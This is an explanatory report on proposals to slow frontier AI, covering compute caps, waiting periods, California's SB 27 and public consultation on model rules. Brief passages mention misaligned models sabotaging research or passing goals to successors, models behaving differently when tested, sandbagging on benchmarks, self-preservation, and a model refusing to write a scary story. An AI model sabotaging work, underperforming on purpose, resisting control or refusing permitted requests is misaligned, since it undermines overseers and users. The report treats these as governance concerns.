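Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion" by a year. In that phase, AI systems do most of the work of improving AI and progress becomes extremely fast. They think a year would most likely be too little to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to put longer-lasting controls in place. They published quickly because they consider the matter urgent, and say they are not very confident in any detail of the proposal.

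The length of the delay depends on how much research slows down when it loses compute. In the example, the cap leaves the developer with 23 percent of its research chips. If progress were proportional to compute, what used to be a year's progress would take 51 months. But researchers would drop their least promising experiments first, and their own ideas would still contribute to progress. If the speed of progress rose with the square root of compute, a year's progress would take 25 months. With the fourth root, it would take 17. These rules are only illustrations, and they leave out AI's growing contribution to research. The estimate depends heavily on an assumption that nobody can test properly until a company makes a cut of this size.

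The AI Futures Project is campaigning for a slowdown, so estimates from people who are not would help. Gan's economic model offers a partial comparison, because a shared limit on research greatly lengthens the takeoff period in it. But his limit is not a 15 percent cap, and he takes his starting level of risk from the AI Futures Project, so his result is not an independent check on the group's estimate.

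A limit on research compute should gain more time than a limit on training runs alone. Lifland warns that if companies only postpone training, their researchers will keep finding better methods, which will accumulate unused in what he calls a "software overhang". Capabilities could then jump when training resumes, and someone could steal the methods in the meantime. Anthropic's six-week training delay has this weakness, as did the six-month pause proposed in 2023.

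### Waiting periods

A waiting period limits which models can help with a company's research, rather than how much research it does, as a compute cap would. In November 2026, Amodei proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve later models. A qualified government agency could lengthen the period substantially. Customers could use the new AI in the meantime, whereas the wait in Qi's model delays the release itself.

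Amodei wants to restrict some forms of recursive self-improvement and allow others. He sees little danger in companies using AI to write code that filters data or to make calculations on their chips more efficient, as they have for years. At the other extreme, a model might build its successor, which would build another, with no human involvement or understanding. Amodei doesn't think AI can do this yet but believes it may be able to soon. A delay gives people time to examine each model before it helps develop the next.

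The same wait matters more as AI research speeds up. Suppose a company takes 180 days to build each model and immediately puts it to work on the next one. A 60-day wait could lengthen the cycle by a third, to 240 days. If AI later reduces the building time to 30 days, the same wait could triple the cycle to 90 days. The real effect would be smaller because researchers could go on using the previous model. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, think that caps and waiting periods go well together because a cap slows research immediately, while a wait has more effect once AI has taken over most of the work.

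Lifland gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of how much a wait would delay two milestones. The first is AI that matches the best human AI researchers and can fully automate their work. The second is AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
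| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The figures are medians of wide ranges, so the delays could well be much shorter or longer even if the group's model is right. For the longer wait, Lifland assumed that the rule would begin in January 2027 and cover every incremental improvement to a model, and he calls that assumption generous. Amodei's version would cover only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company might make a series of upgrades that are each too small to trigger the wait. The table also can't be compared directly with the year that Larsen and Dean expect from a cap, because their estimate is for a different milestone.

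Anthropic has committed to a 14-day wait as an experiment. Parekh, citing Reuters, points out that this is far shorter than the period Amodei wants in law. One reason to start with a short trial is that a company loses ground if it waits and its rivals don't. Lifland's figures for the 14-day wait assume that Anthropic keeps the rule as AI research becomes automated, but he also sees value in the wait as practice. Anthropic's staff would learn, for example, how easily they can keep a new model out of capabilities research while using it for other work.

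The modellers themselves want longer waits. In August, Lifland and colleagues suggested letting companies use only models that had finished training perhaps nine months earlier, and Westover has since suggested six months. A longer wait delays a company's reliance on models that could sabotage its research. Without that delay, a misaligned model could pass its goals on to its successor before anybody noticed.

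### Safety conditions

A compute cap applies equally to harmless and dangerous models, while safety conditions are supposed to distinguish between them. Under these conditions, a developer has to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. If outside auditors find the argument unconvincing, the developer has to stop until it has dealt with their concerns.

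For example, a company could argue that its model lacks the skill to break into a bank, or that monitoring would catch any attempt. Testers can check the model's skill fairly directly, but the first argument stops being true as models improve. The company then has to rely on its safeguards or on evidence that the model wouldn't try. That evidence is harder to get if the model can tell when it is being tested.

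A government could also set a maximum level of risk. In their August proposal, Lifland and colleagues gave the example of less than 1 percent existential risk a month, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster. A developer that stayed just below this limit for a year would run a risk of about 11 percent, and five such developers would together run a risk of about 45 percent if their risks were independent. To keep the total low, a government would need a much stricter limit, which would require assessors to measure very small risks.

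Unlike a compute cap, a risk limit would reward companies for using safer methods. If companies agreed to use algorithms that were safer but ten times less efficient, each would have a lower measured risk. Lifland and colleagues called a risk limit their best guess at the ideal system, though they thought it would take longer to prepare and might be difficult to run well.

By the end of November, Westover was arguing that safety cases were the wrong way to slow AI for now. He would not rely on blocking dangerous releases even if a magic box could reveal whether releasing a model would directly cause harm. A company could improve its methods until it was close to building a dangerous model, and someone could then steal those methods and build it. Westover compares this approach to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is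 may find that the brakes take longer than expected.

Westover writes that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model is safe once it is capable enough to be dangerous. He therefore expects auditors to rely on disputed judgements while companies press them to let development continue. A company could take the same risks as before, but with official approval. Without clear standards, auditors could also favour some companies over others, or hold development back for too long.

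Rivals also find it hard to believe a company that promises to stop when its models become dangerous, but a company that has already slowed down has shown them it is serious. Westover adds that blocking releases discourages companies from releasing models and from testing them on tasks where they might misbehave, so the public might learn less about what the models can do.

Amodei, as quoted by Lifland, would instead stop companies from training or deploying a model that passes a set level of capability "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". Developers whose safeguards keep up could continue, so the public would give up fewer of AI's benefits than under a cap that slows everyone.

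The two sides disagree partly because they expect safety research to take different lengths of time. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks very small, and hopes that an extra year or two would help a great deal. If he is right, developers can expect to meet strict conditions fairly soon. Lifland thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years, in which case an honest auditor would have to reject every sufficiently powerful model for a long time, and strict conditions would amount to a ban.

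Westover's plan includes both kinds of limit. As a stopgap, governments would impose a compute limit or a long waiting period to give researchers time to develop better ways to assess risk. Meanwhile, governments would seek an international ban on building powerful AI until somebody knows how to do it safely.

### Limiting progress itself

A government could also measure capabilities and limit how fast they rise. In August, Lifland and colleagues proposed deciding when to tighten or relax compute limits by using an index that combines many benchmarks, including private ones that developers can't train for. A speed limit in Leicht's sense could use the same kind of index more directly. For example, if the law let a developer's best score rise by three points a quarter, a developer whose new model gained five points would have to keep it out of use until the following quarter.

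Such a rule would be harder to evade with more efficient methods, because it would limit a model's score rather than the resources used to train it. But a developer usually learns a model's exact score only after training it, by which time somebody could steal the model. The rule would also give developers a reason to make their models do badly on the tests. An index can miss the abilities that matter most, since a model's overall score might rise only slightly while the model becomes much better at breaking into computers.

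### California's SB 27

Legislators have begun to turn these ideas into law. On 7 December 2026, State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, in California. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* lists its sponsors as Attorney General Rob Bonta, who is suing OpenAI, and the advocacy groups Encode AI and the Secure AI Project. The bill combines a compute cap with a waiting period and leaves the most important numbers blank:

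| Part of the bill | What it would do | Left blank |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cap | From 1 April 2027, limit the share of compute for frontier AI research, including training, experiments and AI agents | The percentage |
| Waiting period | From 1 April 2027, keep new frontier models out of that research for a set time | The length |
| Monthly reports | Make developers publish their models' capabilities, staff surveys and uses of compute | |
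| State powers | From July 2027, let the Office of Emergency Services limit progress in other ways or require a minimum of compute for safety | |
| Fines | Up to $1 million or a share of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, per violation per day | The share of revenue |

These limits would apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^25 operations and spent over $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past 12 months, counting compute and staff pay. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the limits target the five fastest-moving labs and that the emergency office would adjust the caps every quarter.

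The waiting period would run from the last change to a model's weights, so further training would restart it. During the wait, the developer could train and test the model, sell access to it and use it for safety and security. The developer could not use the model to automate frontier research, or use its outputs to materially improve how it designs or trains frontier models.

The blank for fines matters as much as the other two. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, setting it at 0.1 percent would allow fines of up to $50 million a day for each violation, and 1 percent would allow up to $500 million. Only the attorney general could enforce the law, and could also ask a court to order a company to comply. The bill contains no criminal penalties.

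### Weaknesses its supporters found

The AI Futures Project supports SB 27 and advised the Secure AI Project on it, but also published a long list of problems with the bill. The most serious is that the cap and the waiting period cover only models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Training methods keep improving, so a new model below the threshold may already be better than the larger, older models that a developer could use after waiting several months. The developer could then do its research with small new models and avoid much of the law. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption.

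They also fear that the limits would come too late. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, gives May 2027 as his median date for AI that matches the best human AI researchers, while his co-authors expect it later in 2027. Even the April start is optimistic, because California laws normally take effect in the January after they pass, and starting sooner generally requires an urgency measure, which needs a two-thirds vote in each house. The group calls a delay of about a year from SB 27 quite optimistic.

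Independent verification of the monthly reports would not begin until October 2028, 18 months after the cap. Until then, the regulator would have no power of its own to audit companies, so the state would depend heavily on the companies' own figures.

Those figures could also be misleading without being false, because each developer could choose how to measure its compute. Suppose half of a company's chips are old and half are new, and it does all its research on the old ones. Research takes 33 percent of its compute if it counts each new chip as two old ones, but 20 percent if it counts each new chip as four, even though nothing in its data centres has changed. A common conversion table would remove much of this freedom.

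Other gaps concern who has to comply. Only spending on models above the threshold counts towards the $1 billion, so a company might escape the law by moving its research to smaller models. Start-ups could also use the big developers' newest models for AI research without waiting or affecting the developers' caps, and the results might get back to those developers. Legislators could close that gap by regulating the start-ups too, but the bill would then cover many of the small companies it is meant to spare. The group also thinks the definition of the waiting period is somewhat vague and the civil penalties may be too weak.

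### Support and prospects

In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) endorses the bill, although he writes that a year earlier he would have been too worried about poor or overly aggressive implementation to do so. Some employees of frontier developers also welcomed it in a personal capacity. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI supports it based on what he has heard, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind hopes Google will support it. The pseudonymous AI commentator Roon has mixed feelings because of the percentage cap on compute, but supports other provisions.

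Mowshowitz expects critics to call the bill a gift to the leading developers, and answers that it would disadvantage them because its meaningful restrictions apply only to them. He is right about their position relative to smaller companies, which could keep improving their models without a limit. But a percentage cap would still leave the company with the most compute ahead of the others the bill covers.

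White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that Becker says AI is "just moving too fast" and that the race between developers is outpacing safety checks. White also reports that Adler, the former OpenAI employee who wanted predictable and verifiable pacing, urged Governor-elect Xavier Becerra to make the bill a priority. The legislative session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027, and the bill could change a lot before any vote.

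KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package introduced the same day as SB 27 that includes a stricter proposal, a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. If legislators see a moratorium as the alternative, they may view a cap as the compromise.

Congress could also override the bill. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* reports that a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, would block state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Nobody had formally introduced the draft when the article was published. It could conflict with California's limits even if Congress set no limit on pace itself.

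### Lost benefits and enforcement

A slowdown would delay AI's benefits as well as its dangers, and a year's delay could be fatal for somebody who is seriously ill. Amodei wants to slow down but accepts that this would delay the benefits. He writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

Some opponents of limits fear that AI's benefits might never come. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, considers a future without superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction. wolajacy attributes AI's rapid progress to growing investment, which is driven partly by momentum, and argues that a pause could frighten investors off. Progress would then depend on the slow improvement of chips. This argument applies less to a cap than to a pause, because a cap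 lets companies earn more from existing models. But investors who have paid for rapid progress might still leave if the law slowed it.

KatjaGrace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, replies that the stakes of too much regulation are minuscule compared with those of too little. She also thinks society is unlikely to abandon something so valuable for very long. She compares the worry about too much regulation to that of a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames for fear of never getting warm again.

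The disagreement depends on how much a slowdown would reduce the chance of extinction, as a rough calculation shows. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose AI will eventually prevent one death in ten, so that a year's delay means 6 million extra deaths. With more than 8 billion people alive, that delay would save lives on average if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 0.07 percentage points. If the delay stretched to 20 years because investment collapsed, it would have to reduce the chance by about 1.4 points. This leaves out every other benefit and harm, as well as future generations. Still, people who think a slowdown would lower the risk by several points have good reason to accept even a long delay, and those who expect almost no effect should reject even a short one.

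Enforcement is a problem even for people who accept that trade-off. Leicht thinks input limits are fairly easy to game, and that practical constraints make most ways of pacing AI "almost unworkable today". Limits on American companies could also benefit China. Leicht still expects politicians to try to slow AI soon, and he wants careful methods ready so that they don't resort to blunt ones.

Blunt methods are easier to check. An inspector can see whether a data centre is switched off, but needs detailed records to tell whether it is using 15 or 30 percent of its compute for research. The difficulty of enforcing a partial limit is therefore an argument for a complete halt as well as for no limit.

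## Public input into companies' decisions

SB 27 would limit how fast developers improve their models but would still let them decide how the models behave. A company must decide, for example, whether its chatbot takes sides on abortion, writes erotica for adults or contradicts a user who believes a conspiracy theory. Better engineering can't settle these questions, because people disagree about the right behaviour. Anthropic writes its answers in a document it calls a constitution, and OpenAI writes its own in the Model Spec. Both have asked members of the public what the rules should be, and Meta has asked people in several countries about chatbots and AI agents.

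The organisers of such a consultation make choices at every step that can change the result:

1. Participants. They decide whose views count, such as a sample of one country's adults or people from many countries.
2. Question. They can ask for general rules, such as "be honest", or show people particular answers and ask which is best.
3. Gathering views. People can vote alone or discuss the question first.
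4. Combining views. A formula or a team of staff turns thousands of votes into one result.
5. Translation. Staff write the result up as rules, or use it to train a model.
6. Report. The company can publish what it changed and what it refused to change.

### One rule from start to finish

Anthropic went through all six steps in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public participation in technology. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,002 American adults proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. They used Polis, an online platform where people agree with, disagree with or skip short statements. The organisers supplied 21 statements as examples, and participants had to vote on 30 before adding their own. Participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators then removed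 duplicates, nonsense, insults and irrelevant proposals, which left 275.

Polis had sorted the participants into two groups with different patterns of opinion, and a statement needed agreement from at least 72 percent of each group to be kept. Three of the remaining statements asked for AI that was accessible to people with disabilities, understanding of them, and adaptable to their needs. The researchers merged them into rule 14 of a 75-rule public constitution. Under that rule, the model was to prefer whichever response was most understanding of people with disabilities and most accessible to them.

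Anthropic trained a model on these rules with a method called Constitutional AI. The model writes two responses to a prompt, and a second model judges which one better fits a given rule. A third model learns from many such judgements to score responses, and the first model then learns to write responses that score well. For comparison, Anthropic trained another model the same way on the company's own 58-rule constitution.

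The researchers compared the two models on a test of social bias. The test includes questions about people that can't be answered from the information given, and measures how much a model relies on stereotypes. The public model was less biased in all nine categories, with a comparatively large difference for disability. Rule 14 may explain this, but the public constitution also had several other rules about fairness and objectivity. To isolate the effect of rule 14, the researchers would have needed to train a third model without it.

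Otherwise the models performed about equally well. The public model scored 72.3 percent on a general knowledge test and Anthropic's scored 72.4 percent. People who tried both found Anthropic's model slightly more harmless, by a margin equivalent to preferring it about 53 percent of the time. The public model's answers to opinion polls were two to three percentage points less like those of Americans across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give opinions, as the public's rules on impartiality encouraged.

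Some rules had effects that their supporters probably didn't intend. One required the model to choose the least scary response. When a user asked for a very scary story about death, the public model refused, while the other model wrote one.

Both were small research models. *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's own account from October 2023, describes several problems. Early versions apologised for harmful behaviour when a user typed "hey". Anthropic also used the same training prompts for both models, which it thinks was probably a mistake because some of the public's rules may have had no relevant prompts. The researchers had no direct measure of whether the model followed its rules.

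In March 2024, Anthropic added a principle on respect for disability rights to the constitution for its Claude 3 models, crediting the experiment. It has since replaced that constitution with a much longer one, *Claude's constitution*, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues. The document states that Amanda Askell of Anthropic wrote most of the text, with contributions from many people inside and outside the company and from several Claude models.

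### Combining views when people disagree

A simple majority vote would let a large group overrule a small one every time, so Polis offers a measure called group-aware consensus. The software maps participants so that people who voted alike are close together, then divides them into groups. It scores each statement by taking the share of each group that agrees with it and multiplying those shares together.

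About 65 percent of participants were in one group and 35 percent in the other. Suppose that 98 percent of the larger group and 65 percent of the smaller one agree with a statement. The statement then has about 86 percent support overall but scores only 0.98 × 0.65 = 0.64. A statement with 86 percent support in each group has the same overall support but scores 0.74. With the cut-off at 0.723, Anthropic would keep only the second statement.

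*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, describes the process as a kind of majority rule. The formula protects a minority whose members vote alike on many questions and so form their own group, but not one whose members are spread across the groups. If a tenth of each group belonged to a religion that objected to a statement, and everyone else agreed, the statement would score 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and pass.

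The cut-off was also partly arbitrary, because the researchers took the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95, the number of distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution. With more groups, the same cut-off would have been much harder to reach, since five groups that each agreed by 90 percent would produce a score of only 0.59. Chance also affected the scores. Each participant voted on about 34 statements, so a statement received at most about 139 votes on average, perhaps 49 of them from the smaller group. With so few votes, a measured agreement of 85 percent could easily reflect a true figure anywhere from 75 to 95 percent.

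Keeping only the statements that both groups accept leaves out the hardest questions. The public constitution omits a statement that the AI should put the common good ahead of individual rights, and another that it should put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare, because neither had enough support in both groups. A model still has to answer users who ask about taxes or vaccination, and without a rule its answers depend on the developer's choices or on whatever it learned elsewhere. The researchers also did not specify which of the remaining rules take priority when they conflict.

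The remaining principles can be very vague. Under the public constitution, the model should choose the response with the "most good qualities" and the one that is "most worthwhile". Huang and colleagues found little polarisation and suggest that public participation could transcend partisan divides, but people can easily agree on good qualities without agreeing on what they are. The researchers also note that people may share a principle and differ over how to apply it.

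OpenAI has tried preserving disagreements in the public input it collects. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) presents criteria from about 1,000 people for how a chatbot should answer 986 prompts. One version of the data keeps every usable criterion, an average of 15 per prompt. The other keeps up to four per prompt that are popular and compatible with each other. When a user asks about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, for example, the full version includes both a request for relevant Islamic context and a request to leave out religious commentary, while the short version includes neither.

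In a follow-up study, the two versions matched the crowd's average ranking of new answers on 75 and 76 percent of comparisons. Dropping the conflicts seems to make very little difference to predicting what the crowd prefers on average. But an average doesn't show how much the minority lost, and Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short version often reflects the dominant perspectives among participants.

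### What the companies did next

OpenAI began seeking public input through two projects in 2023. In one, 1,000 Americans wrote down what they most wanted from efforts to make AI safe and ranked one another's answers. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization*, OpenAI agreed to "consider and respond to" the results. The other, Democratic Inputs to AI, gave ten outside teams $100,000 each to develop ways of consulting the public. One team's paper, *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023), reports 75 to 81 percent support for the guidelines its process created, and at least 70 to 75 percent in every demographic group checked, including groups defined by religion and political party.

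OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared the public's preferences with the company's own rules, the Model Spec. About 1,000 people from 19 countries each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts, ranking four possible answers to each and explaining their rankings. OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and its rankings matched the participants' about 80 percent of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Asking people about particular answers revealed their disagreements with the company much more clearly than asking about a rule such as "be objective" would have.

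Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided whether to adopt them. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the company accepted a change on political content for broad audiences, refused one on political content tailored to particular audiences, and postponed one on erotica for adults. OpenAI didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant, whereas the grant-funded team had measured support for its finished guidelines.

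Meta chose a slower method, the Deliberative Poll, with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Participants answer a survey, discuss the issues in small groups, and then take the survey again. Organisers can see how opinions change once people have thought about a subject, but the participants are then no longer typical of a public that hasn't. The lab's *Navigating the Future of AI* describes the first forum on generative AI, in October 2023. Social Media Today reported that majorities in all four participating countries thought AI had had a positive impact. A year later, Meta asked people in five other countries how AI agents should interact with users and how far agents should act on their own initiative to personalise their services. Stanford published those results in April 2025.

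| Scheme | Participants | What they did | What the company did with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | 1,002 in the US | Wrote and voted on rules | Trained a test model, later added one principle to Claude |
| OpenAI, 2023 | 1,000 in the US | Ranked priorities for safety | Promised to consider and respond |
| Meta, 2023 | 1,545 in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US | Discussed chatbots | Used it to inform decisions |
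| Meta, 2024 | 887 in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey | Discussed AI agents | Used it to inform decisions |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About 1,000 in 19 countries | Ranked answers | Changed some rules after internal review |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 51,993 in the US | Answered a survey | Published it, with no promise to change any rule |

The survey in the last row is the first in a series that Anthropic plans to repeat and extend to other countries. It is about fifty times the size of the 2023 experiment but required less of participants, who chose from lists instead of writing rules. OpenAI also continued its work into 2026, with Hitzig and colleagues' data in January. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) reports that many changes since the first version came from public feedback. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, and staff from across the company approve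 the final text.

### Who controls the question and the answer

In 1969, Sherry Arnstein, a former US government adviser on citizen participation in urban programmes, ranked forms of participation by how much power they gave people. She counted consultation as tokenism if nothing guaranteed that officials would act on what they heard. The same objection applies to AI companies that consult the public, because they can claim public approval for rules the public had no power to change.

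Participants in Anthropic's experiment read in their instructions that they would "play a part in the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab". Anthropic used their rules in a research model and, as far as it has disclosed, used one principle in a product. This gave participants some influence, but much less than most people would have expected from the instructions.

The organisers also have power before anyone votes, because they decide which statements to remove. In Anthropic's experiment, the Collective Intelligence Project moderated the statements alone, using criteria set in advance. It removed a proposal to keep AI from people with criminal records because the organisers wanted values for the model, not rules about who could use it. It also removed a request that the AI report illegal activity, because the model couldn't do so. Both decisions are defensible, but a modern AI agent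 could report illegal activity, and a company might not want the public to decide whether it should.

In OpenAI's survey, OpenAI chose the prompts, and participants never had to read the Model Spec itself. The 80 percent agreement therefore means that people's choices among a few prepared answers usually matched an AI model's reading of OpenAI's rules, not that 80 percent of people approve of those rules. OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably affected that reading.

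Companies can have good reasons to overrule participants. People who judge political messages one at a time can't see what might happen if someone used AI to send millions of them, each written for its recipient. OpenAI says its reviewers considered this risk of mass manipulation. But OpenAI also profits from its models, and it alone decides which reasons are good enough. In 2025 it published its decisions to overrule participants, which at least lets outsiders dispute them. Democracy Technologies quotes a Meta representative who called the company's commitment to public input "very real" while the company was still working out how best to use that input. Meta promises only that the findings will "inform" its decisions, which makes it hard to show that it has ignored them.

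### People the samples leave out

Anthropic wanted a sample that resembled American adults in age, gender, income and region. But it admitted only people who had both talked about generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. Without this filter, pilot studies had produced confused or off-topic statements. Huang and colleagues thought the filter would not bias the sample too much, because 58 percent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by then. But the filter required much more than having heard of ChatGPT, and it excluded people who pay no attention to AI but may still lose work to it.

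A national sample can overlook people in other countries. Anthropic's constitution had four rules about avoiding offence to people from non-Western or less wealthy countries. The public constitution has none, even though the organisers' example statements included one in favour of respecting non-Western perspectives. People around the world use Claude, so a constitution written only by Americans would affect many people who had no vote on it.

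OpenAI's 2025 survey reached more countries, but about a third of the participants lived in the United States and everyone had to read English. Meta's second forum on generative AI covered countries that the other schemes had largely missed. A larger budget could pay for translation and for people's time, but a company would still have to decide how much weight to give each country. It would favour India and China if it counted every person equally, and countries where more people can afford the product if it counted only customers.

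Ordinary people may also overlook dangers that specialists worry about. In its own constitution, Anthropic asked the model to show less interest in preserving or copying itself. The public constitution forbids the model from ruling or eradicating humanity, but has no rule about self-preservation, which researchers study as an early sign that a model could escape control. Companies could let experts explain such risks before people vote, as organisers of deliberative polls usually do, or set minimum safety rules that are not put to a vote.

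### Behaviour, pace and rivals

Almost all the schemes concern how models should behave, so a developer could adopt every rule in the public constitution and still train its next model as fast as it liked. Huang and colleagues accept that their method doesn't cover a company's organisational or governance decisions, and warn that it could do harm by distracting from those decisions.

In a survey by Anthropic (2026), 27 percent of respondents chose slowing AI development for safety as one of the three best ways to make AI serve humanity. Nearly half chose legal liability for AI companies. Only 15 percent trusted the companies to decide how AI is developed and used, the lowest share for any institution in the survey. Anthropic concluded that AI companies alone should not set the direction of AI, but it gave respondents no say over its own plans.

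Commercial pressure helps explain why companies rarely let the public make decisions for them. Rules about tone or fairness usually do a developer's business little harm, and customers may like the result. But rules on behaviour can also drive customers away. For example, a horror writer whose chatbot refuses to write frightening scenes will probably switch to another. If the public told a company to wait six months before training its next model, the company would fall behind rivals that had not consulted the public.

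Developers could reduce this problem by consulting the public together and adopting the same rules. Competition law would probably allow shared rules on behaviour, as it does other common standards. But a joint panel that set release dates would carry the same legal risk as any other agreement between developers on when to release.

### What would make public input binding

A company can give the public the final say on some questions, and at least one technology company has tried. In 2009, Facebook, now Meta, promised to follow the result of user votes on changes to its terms if at least 30 percent of active users took part. In December 2012, about 88 percent of some 670,000 voters opposed a set of changes that included ending this voting system. Facebook had around a billion users, so roughly 300 million would have had to vote for the result to be binding. The company treated the vote as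 advisory and made the changes.

A randomly chosen panel of a thousand people can represent a billion without most of the billion having to vote. Meta has shown that a company can give up some control to outsiders. Since 2020, it has had to follow its Oversight Board's decisions on whether individual posts stay up, unless doing so would break the law. The board's advice on general policy isn't binding, though, and the public doesn't choose its members.

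OpenAI's promise to consider and respond, and Meta's to be informed, fall well short of this. For an AI developer's consultation to be binding, the company would have to give up control at several points:

- Before the vote, an independent organiser would choose the participants and the questions, and the company would publish how much support a proposal needs.
- The company could reject a result only for reasons it had listed in advance, such as a conflict with the law or a serious danger, and an outside body would judge whether the reason applied.
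- The company would have a deadline for changing its rules and its models.
- Outside testers would check that the models followed the new rules. OpenAI now publishes tests of how well its models follow the Model Spec, and evaluators could use similar ones.

Breaking the promise would also need to carry a penalty. A company could write the promise into its charter or into a contract with the organiser. Even a public statement could have legal force, since officials can sue companies that deceive consumers, and California's attorney general is already suing OpenAI over its promises about safety. Companies have good reason to promise only to "consider" the public's views, because it would be very hard to prove in court that they had broken that promise.

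A company would give up fairly little by accepting binding rules on behaviour, because it could limit them to questions with several safe answers. For decisions about pace, a conditional promise would be easier to accept. A panel could decide how much the company should slow down if its rivals did the same, and the decision would be binding only once its rivals had agreed. Anthropic already makes some commitments in its safety framework depend on rivals in this way, but its own staff wrote the conditions.

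## Public input into law and the pace of development

A company that let a public panel slow it down would still have to worry about rivals without one. A law can slow every developer at once, so people who want a say over the pace of AI can achieve more through legislators and regulators than by advising a single company. In the United States they have four main ways to do it:

| Route | Who takes part | What power it has | How long it takes |
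|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | Citizens who vote | Voters choose legislators, who then decide on AI and everything else | Up to two years until the next congressional election, then months or years for a bill |
| Public comment | Anyone, including companies and foreigners | An agency must consider comments on a draft rule but need not follow them | Usually 30 to 60 days to comment, often a year or more for the final rule |
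| Ballot measures | Voters in a town or state | Usually binding, sometimes advisory | Several months to two years |
| Deliberative assemblies | A few dozen to a few hundred people, usually drawn by lot | Almost always advisory | A day to several months |

In public comment, the quality of an argument matters more than the number of people making it, because a court can strike down a federal rule if the agency ignored a serious objection. But comments have this force only when an agency has the power to make rules, and CAISI has no such power over frontier developers. New York's new AI office can make rules, and state law generally gives the public 60 days to comment on a draft. The White House received more than 10,000 comments when it asked for them before writing its 2025 AI Action Plan, but officials didn't have to answer any of them because the plan wasn't a rule.

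### What Americans told pollsters

In late September 2026, the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, asked 2,140 American adults about the speed of AI development in the country. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64 percent thought it was "too fast", 27 percent "about right" and 8 percent "too slow". The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans answered "too fast". Amodei's first essay on pacing had put the idea of a slowdown in the news two weeks earlier, which may have raised the "too fast" figures somewhat.

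About 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many wanted it to protect workers. About half rated promoting innovation that highly, and slightly fewer did so for competing with China. Since 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast and 50 percent considered promoting innovation a high priority for the government, at least 14 percent must have held both views.

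It is therefore hard to know what the 64 percent want. Someone who answered "too fast" may want a compute cap, help for people who lose their jobs, or just fewer AI features on their phone. The question didn't mention any policies or their drawbacks. If a pollster asked whether to delay new models by a year and explained that some new medicines would also arrive a year later, some of the 64 percent would probably say no. Some people who answered "about right" might accept the delay after hearing about the July attack.

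The wording of the question matters a great deal. When Anthropic's survey asked people to choose among a slowdown and other remedies, only 27 percent chose a slowdown. The gap between 64 and 27 percent suggests that many people who dislike the pace of development would choose another remedy first. It doesn't measure a change in opinion, because the two surveys had different samples and questions.

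Polls in other countries have mostly asked about AI in general, not the pace of its development. In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. In the median country, 34 percent were more concerned than excited, compared with 50 percent in the United States and 16 percent in South Korea. In a 47-country study that year by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, 70 percent of respondents thought AI needed regulation. Support for rules is common around the world, but Americans are unusually worried, so a slowdown that suits them might be less welcome in South Korea.

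### The 2026 elections

An election forces candidates to take positions, but voters can't vote on a candidate's view on AI separately from the rest of the platform. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 percent of Americans trusted neither party on AI, while 23 percent trusted the Democrats more and 21 percent trusted the Republicans more. Only 31 percent approved of how President Trump was handling AI.

Two networks of super PACs tried to influence the choice. A super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with the candidates. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, puts their spending at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats:

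| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Light regulation, with one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
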